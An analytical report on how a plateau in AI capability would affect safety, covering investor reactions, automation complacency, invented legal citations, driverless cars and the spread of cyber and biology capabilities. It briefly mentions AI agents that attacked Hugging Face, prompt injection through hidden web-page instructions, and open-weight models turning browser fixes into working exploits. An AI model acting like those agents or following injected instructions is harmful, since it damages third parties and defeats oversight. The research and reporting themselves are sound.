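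The developers that catch up may also be less careful. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published grades for eight developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems as capable as people. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they don't reliably show how often a product fails. Still, if the D-grade developers caught up with the leaders during a plateau, more of the world's best models would come from companies with weak safety practices, even if no company's practices got worse.

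There are also good reasons to expect a plateau to help safety. When a new model is unlikely to give its developer a decisive advantage, the developer loses less by testing it for another two months. Developers usually excuse haste by saying that a less careful rival will otherwise build a more capable model first, but this is less convincing when capabilities are barely improving. Safety researchers could also study the same model for years, whereas today they often have weeks before its successor arrives.

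Investors don't always punish a company for delay, even in a fast race. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day its chief executive announced that the company would postpone its next large training run by six weeks for safety reasons. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, says that investors saw the delay as a sign of strength. But Anthropic also joined a major share index and received a favourable forecast from an analyst that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

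Customers would pay for some kinds of safety. In the earlier example of an agent that changes customer accounts, a check that missed one error in 20 instead of one in five was worth 45 minutes of working time per task. A developer could sell such a check even if its model was no better than anyone else's. Courts and insurers might add to the demand. Businesses that use AI for easy work have less reason to pay, as the rush to cheap models showed, but a plateau would bring AI into riskier work where errors cost more.

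A business will pay to stop an agent deleting its database, because the business bears the loss. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger using the same model to attack a hospital. A lonely user may prefer a flattering chatbot to an honest one. So if models stop improving, market pressure would probably make business products more dependable, do less for consumer products that make money from users' attention, and do very little to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse would depend mostly on developers' own commitments and on the law.

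### Crashes without plateaus

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, worries that a plateau could set off a financial crash. He told The Guardian around the turn of 2026 that many of the people investing trillions in AI expect progress to continue at about its current pace, but that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* also quotes him as saying that a stall is the less likely outcome.

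David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argued that only artificial general intelligence could justify the spending proposed for the next decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagreed, pointing out that oil and gas companies spend some $600 billion a year. He thought AI could repay a similar sum by changing advertising, search and software. The $725 billion planned for 2026 already exceeds that figure. But much of Evans's argument would still hold if models stopped improving, since a company can sell more advertising with the models it already has.

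The fall in AI shares in November 2026 severely tested investors' confidence, though models were still improving. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal, which alarmed investors partly because Nvidia helps to finance the data centres that buy its chips. By 25 November the Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies had lost more than 43% since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

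Analysts mostly blamed the sell-off on things other than the models. CBS News' *Stocks plummet as Jensen Huang rebound rally fades* lists new tariffs, expected rises in interest rates, Nvidia's management and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made limits on data centres more likely. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), an analyst at the bank MUFG calls Huang's return to Nvidia a sideshow and points to doubts about whether the industry can keep financing its expansion at higher interest rates. Reuters found that 60 of 86 large technology-heavy companies had better earnings forecasts than three months before, but the shares of 37 of those 60 had fallen.

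Meanwhile, as thezvi reports, AI systems kept producing mathematical proofs, and early users praised Google's Neon. So investors can lose confidence without a plateau in capability. If they had withdrawn enough money to stop the largest training runs, the crash would have come before the plateau, the reverse of the order Bengio described.

Anthropic's flotation, the first by a frontier AI company, showed how unsettled investor opinion was. The company sold shares at $83 on 18 November, raising about $81 billion, plus $26 billion from private investors, in the largest flotation on record. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. On 20 November they lost 9%, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, but by 3 December they were 45%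 above the $83 sale price.

No news about Claude's abilities could explain swings that large in two weeks. The company's value depends on growth many years away, and small changes in assumptions change it greatly. The research firm Morningstar estimated a fair price of $92 a share, assuming revenue would grow nearly sevenfold in five years, or about 48% a year, but its scenarios ranged from $25 to $188, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026). If capability plateaued, nearly all of that growth would have to come from wider use.

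The companies in most danger are those that borrowed to build. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, increased its revenue by 168% over the year to the third quarter and still lost $709 million. By late November, investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on some of its bonds. If such a company failed, its chips would still work, and a buyer could rent them out for far less because it wouldn't have to recoup their original price. AI could then spread faster after a crash than before. If a developer failed, its customers might keep using its models, or copies of them, after the staff who knew the models' faults had left.

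## How people and institutions get used to faulty systems

Most safeguards for an unreliable system depend at some point on a person noticing when it is wrong. People tend to check a machine less once they are used to it being right (automation complacency), and they may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. The earlier calculation of when an agent is worth using doesn't account for any decline in checking over time. Organisations can also come to accept a known fault because it hasn't yet caused a disaster (normalisation of deviance). All of this can happen while the model stays the same, and a plateau in capability would leave years for it to develop.

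### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong, and even motivated people can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. The operator also has to take over when the computer fails, and so must handle the most unusual situations with little recent practice. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

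Complacency usually begins with a sensible decision. A new user checks everything and finds few errors. Checking takes time away from other work, so the user starts to skim. Nothing bad seems to happen, partly because errors are rare and partly because some missed errors go unnoticed. The user takes this as a sign that skimming is safe, and skims more.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the standard review of the research, finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect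 Automation* by letting people work with a reliable aid for a while and then making it give incorrect advice or none at all.

In one of the best-known experiments, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. This is a concern if AI capability plateaus, because a system's reliability might then stay the same for years, as it did in the condition where people missed the most faults.

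Experiments with language models have found similar effects within a single session. In a study of 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked on this problem without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used AI. In a small 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, while those with error-free advice scored about 85%. All the doctors had recently completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

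These experiments show that people often follow a model's mistakes, but not that this becomes more common over time. Nobody has followed the same users of one unchanging model for several years, so the argument that people grow more complacent about language models relies largely on research into older machines.

### How a better system can let more errors through

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of those 200 errors miss 20. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1%. The reviewers now find mistakes half as often, so they become less careful and catch only 60%. They miss 40 of the 100 errors, twice as many as before.

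| Errors in 10,000 cases | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 200 | 60% | 80 |

Halving the error rate makes up for a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, but not for a larger fall. If the catch rate falls to 60%, the system has to make a quarter as many errors to keep the number missed at 20. The bottom row, where the error rate doesn't improve, is the most relevant to a plateau. There, if loss of attention lowers the catch rate from 90% to 60%, missed errors quadruple from 20 to 80.

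The catch rates in this example are invented, but real ones can fall by that much. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything conclude sooner that nothing is there. Someone reviewing the output of an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time is in much the same position.

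Some direct evidence also suggests that a better aid can lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from an algorithm. Recruiters whose algorithm was right about 85% of the time put in less effort than those whose algorithm was right about 75% of the time, and their assessments were less accurate as a result. This was one experiment on one kind of work, and a large enough improvement in the algorithm would presumably have outweighed the lost effort.

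Managers can also reduce checking while everyone stays attentive. This happened at a software company studied by He and colleagues, where people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes as AI increased the number of changes. A company could do the same during a plateau because the same reviewers had more work to check.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

An attentive reviewer still has to know what a mistake looks like. The most discussed evidence that AI can erode this knowledge comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors performed differently without the software after they had begun using it for other patients.

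*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Of these, 795 took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

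The decline is serious because doctors who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in the patients, the season or other conditions at the clinics may have contributed to the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to having possible adenomas marked on the screen, and searched less actively without that help.

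A Norwegian trial fits that explanation better than a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before the software and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but they showed no significant gain after it was removed, when the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

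The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their trial could have missed a modest effect, because it measured growths of all kinds rather than adenomas alone and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after it was introduced. In a plateau, hospitals would probably keep the software, so the Polish situation would be the usual one, and the possibility that skills recover once the software is removed would be less reassuring.

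Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked it for explanations tended to score about as well as the programmers without it, while those who let it write the code mostly scored below 40%.

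Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the same split in a 2025 study of almost a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on an exam where no one could use it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

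Losing a skill does harm when people still need it, and while AI stays below human level, they still need to be able to do the parts of a job it can't do and recognise when it has gone wrong. Most people who check AI's work in 2026 learned their trade without it. If a plateau lasted ten or fifteen years, many of them would retire, and their successors would have learned with an AI assistant. Whether those successors could check AI's work would depend partly on whether their schools and employers had used AI more like Bastani's hint-giving tutor or more like the ordinary chatbot.

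### When a known fault becomes normal

Complacent users don't expect errors, but an organisation can also know that a fault exists and gradually stop treating it as a reason to act. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it damaged one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought more damage. Each time, the engineers explained it, and the flight's safe return seemed to confirm the explanation. They came to expect damage that they had first seen as a departure from the design. On the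 night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

Popular accounts, such as *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025), emphasise that officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known fault. Vaughan's account is more unsettling because the people in it were mostly following NASA's procedures. Each decision went only slightly further than the last, and nobody had to decide whether to accept the whole risk at once.

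A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last flight. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, a run that long would still happen 79% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights provided little evidence for one estimate over the other. At the usual 95% level of confidence, they could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

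The same calculation applies to AI agents. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a disaster, its owner can be fairly confident that the chance of a disaster is below 0.3% per task. Over a million tasks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 disasters.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red. He uses the term for gradually relying too much on the output of language models, especially in agents. Developers know, and warn customers in their documentation, that this output can be wrong and that an outsider can manipulate it, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. Companies still give agents access to email and files, and they take the lack of attacks as a sign that they are secure. Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, worries that nobody will take these weaknesses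 seriously until one of them causes a loss large enough to make headlines.

AI users can't detect near misses as easily as NASA could. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after each flight and could measure the damage, but a company whose agent nearly leaked its customer records may never find out. But AI companies don't always get used to their incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and documented work on safety grew faster afterwards. That incident was public and embarrassing, whereas the process Vaughan described mainly involves small faults that an organisation can explain away.

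### False citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. The legal profession has known this since June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief written with ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists ten invented cases in that dispute. Willison (2025), in a post about the database, recalls hoping that the story would teach lawyers to avoid the mistake.

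Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His database held 116 cases in May 2025 and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 by October 2026.

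The rate of new cases may have levelled off, though at a high level. Fortune (2026) reported in May that about five new cases were appearing each day, up from two or three per month in the period before Charlotin began collecting them. Charlotin's database held 1,398 cases in early May, so it grew by about five a day both before then and in the five months after. This is only a rough guide to what lawyers are doing, because Charlotin also adds older cases and relies on other people to send cases in.

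The models are part of the reason. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Leading research tools made for lawyers also make errors, in 17% to 33% of their answers according to a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

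An error rate of 6.57% can easily make people complacent. A lawyer who checks three random citations will find nothing wrong about 82% of the time. But if errors are independent, a brief with 20 unchecked citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case.

An Illinois case shows how several layers of checking can fail together. In December 2025 a court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had drafted part of a brief with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer reviewed the brief but didn't consider checking the cases part of that job. The firm had once required its leaders to approve any use of AI in a brief, but later required only that users check the output carefully. Several of its lawyers, including the partner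 who wrote the draft, had published articles warning about unverified AI.

Even a direct warning doesn't always make people check AI output. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed false citations three times, once in his reply to an order asking him to explain the earlier ones. The judge ruled against his client in February 2026, ending the case, and in October ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

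Most penalties are much milder. Vaquill puts the median payment in American cases involving lawyers at $3,000, and only 116 of 587 such cases led to professional discipline. Courts have become stricter in 2026. A federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. A federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned over a brief with invented quotations, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. At least one state has changed its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

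AI fabrications have also appeared in the work of judges, who are supposed to catch them. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. A law clerk had drafted the order with AI, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A judge in Oklahoma has admitted to something similar.

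Habituation doesn't explain all of these cases. About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, many of whom have never been to court before and so can't have become used to relying on AI for court filings. The number of cases could also have risen even if the average lawyer became more careful, because the use of AI has grown enormously and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors. The stronger evidence for habituation comes from the lawyers who knew about the fault, had rules against it and filed the citations anyway.

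### Cars that need watching and cars that don't

Driver assistance offers a longer record of how people behave around imperfect automation. Some systems steer and brake by themselves but need a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Others drive without anyone at the wheel, though only in certain places. Google tested the first kind with its employees in about 2013. They had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them, but some put on make-up or fell asleep. The project, which later became Waymo, gave up on this kind of system and worked on cars that needed no driver.

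In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. The person employed to watch the road had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The board blamed her distraction and faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency. The company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its managers rarely looked at recordings of them at work.

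Ordinary drivers have had similar trouble. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was suspected of being in use. In 109 of them it could tell how long the danger had been visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. The agency concluded in April 2024 that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings, but further crashes led the agency to investigate whether the recall had worked.

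A driverless car has no driver to become complacent, but the company running it can still fail. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

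Waymo publishes the most favourable evidence for cars that need no one to watch them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

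Waymo chose the comparison, but the comparison uses crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the underlying data. The cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the figures don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. The figures also provide little evidence about deaths, because Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and we would expect only about three over this distance with human drivers.

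The lesson for a plateau is that an almost reliable system with a bored supervisor may be more dangerous than either a worse system or one that needs no supervisor. But the comparison with driving has limits. Waymo avoided the need for a supervisor by improving its technology for well over a decade. General AI could not do that during a plateau and would have to rely on narrow products, which can sometimes become dependable enough to run alone. Drivers also have only seconds to react, whereas someone checking a contract has hours, so better working habits should help more in an office than on the road. The greatest difference is that crashes are hard to miss and regulators can count the miles driven, while a wrong sentence in a medical record may go unnoticed for years and nobody counts how many sentences AI has written.

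### Learning or getting used to it?

People don't always come to trust a machine more over time. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). Some people rely on machines too little. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced Norwegian doctors may have gained nothing from the colonoscopy software partly because they disliked using it. A plateau would also give users years to learn which of a model's answers need the closest checking.

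Aviation shows how a whole industry can learn from its errors. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Analysts look for patterns in the reports and warn airlines, manufacturers and regulators. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, though much of that record is due to better aircraft and training. Aviation has also had trouble with automation. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. The American regulator later urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

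Airlines and law firms both knew that their systems could fail, but they seem to have differed mainly in what happened after an error. A pilot's report could lead to a new procedure or a redesigned warning for every crew, whereas a fine mostly taught only the lawyer who received it, and sometimes he didn't learn from it either. Feedback also has to quickly reach the person who missed the error. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes, but a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, if at all, so the doctor can grow more confident while performing worse.

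A team that checks less may have learned where the system is safe, or it may have become complacent. A manager can find out which by planting known errors in the work and recording how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Reviewers who have learned the system's weak points will check fewer cases overall but still catch most of the planted errors of the kinds it usually makes, while complacent reviewers will miss more of these too. Such a test would be easier to keep up during a plateau, since errors collected from one year's model would still resemble those of the next.

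## How dangerous capabilities reach more people

The companies with the most capable models can watch how customers use them, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. These controls work only while a would-be attacker can't get a similarly capable model elsewhere. In a plateau, other developers would match the leaders, and some would publish their models' weights. The number of people able to misuse AI could therefore grow for years even if the leading models did not improve.

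### Cheaper training and a frozen frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how dangerous capabilities would reach more people. A model's performance depends on how much money its developer invests, how much computation chips provide for that money, and how well algorithms use the computation. Chips and algorithms improve over time, so a developer needs less money to reach a given performance (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget reaches a higher performance (the performance effect).

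The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation that chips provided per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together, those rates make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year, or 160 times cheaper over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

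Suppose a leading developer spends 100 times as much as a small rival. At that rate, the rival reaches the leader's starting level after about three years and eight months. If progress continues, the leader will have moved just as far ahead by then, but on a plateau, greater efficiency gives the leader no new abilities, so the rival catches up. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders might still dominate the market by locking in their customers, but that wouldn't stop criminals from getting the capability.

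A shortage of chips would slow this process but not stop it, since better algorithms alone would still make training about 2.5 times cheaper each year on these figures. A pause agreed by the leading developers wouldn't stop it either, because if it lasted long enough, more and more outsiders could afford to train the models the leaders had agreed not to build.

### How far behind open-weight models are

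Most attackers won't train a model. They can wait for somebody else to publish one, which takes much less than three years. The table shows several estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models. The cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

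| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Judging by these figures, open-weight models would probably match a frozen frontier in under a year, though it might take longer than the four-month average. In May 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open-weight developers who improved only as fast as OpenAI did would need that long to close the gap.

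Catching up also seems to take less computing power than leading. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two points of it on the same index. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training computation as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Usual efficiency gains would explain much less than an 11-fold saving in six months. Moonshot may have learned from what the leaders had already done, or its model may be better at benchmarks than at other work.

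The lag could be longer after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder. A plateau that began just after such a jump would give defenders more time than the average lag implies.

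All these estimates also assume that a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing the weights of their best models. If capability plateaus, they might publish more freely because rivals would have the same abilities anyway, or they might withhold the weights because they had nothing else valuable left to sell.

### What three years of falling costs would mean

Once someone publishes a model, an attacker has to pay only to run it, not to train it. Estimates of how fast that cost falls conflict, which matters little over a few months but a great deal over several years. AISI found that running Claude Opus 4.6 once through a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85. The table applies to that cost the yearly rates of decline estimated by Zhu, by Gundlach and colleagues, and by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI.

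| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall over three years | The $85 run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token at constant quality | 40% | 4.6-fold | $18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 27-fold | $3.15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 125- to 1,000-fold | 9 to 68 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost of a benchmark score | 13-fold | 2,200-fold | 4 cents |

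An attacker who switches to the cheapest adequate model will probably do better than Zhu's figure, but the thirteenfold rate is probably too fast for a plateau. Emberson and Roodman's slower rate for older scores is a 32% fall in price each quarter. At that rate, prices would fall roughly a hundredfold over three years, and the $85 run would cost less than a dollar.

Some of this had already happened by July 2026. DeepSeek released V4-Pro five months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run of the simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far through the attack as Opus 4.5 did, so the low price for easy tasks doesn't yet mean that hard ones are cheap too.

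### Cyberattacks that can afford to fail

Criminals lose little when an attempt fails, so errors that make an agent a bad purchase for a business matter much less to them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has long protected ordinary organisations, because attackers concentrated their expertise on valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. If agents can tailor attacks cheaply, small and neglected systems become worth attacking too.

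Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds, a rate invented for this example. At $85 an attempt, each success costs $17,000, which rules out most small businesses as targets. At $1.19 an attempt, each success costs $238, so many more victims are worth attacking even though the agent is no more capable.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build their own offensive agents under strict controls, and they reason about future attacks more than they document past ones. Still, Bengio and colleagues report security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations.

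AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes a simulation might still fail against a well-defended company, though it would have a better chance against a poorly defended one.

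In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers have always needed a short time after publishing a fix to install it on users' machines, but few attackers had the skill to exploit that delay. If capability plateaued, more attackers could exploit it each year unless software makers shortened it.

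### Biology, where knowledge isn't enough

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. These scores measure how well models answer questions about laboratory work, which is different from doing it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

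The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no one told them how to do the work. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

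The models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. A higher share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

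So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would have taken roughly 300 people in each group, by a standard calculation. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

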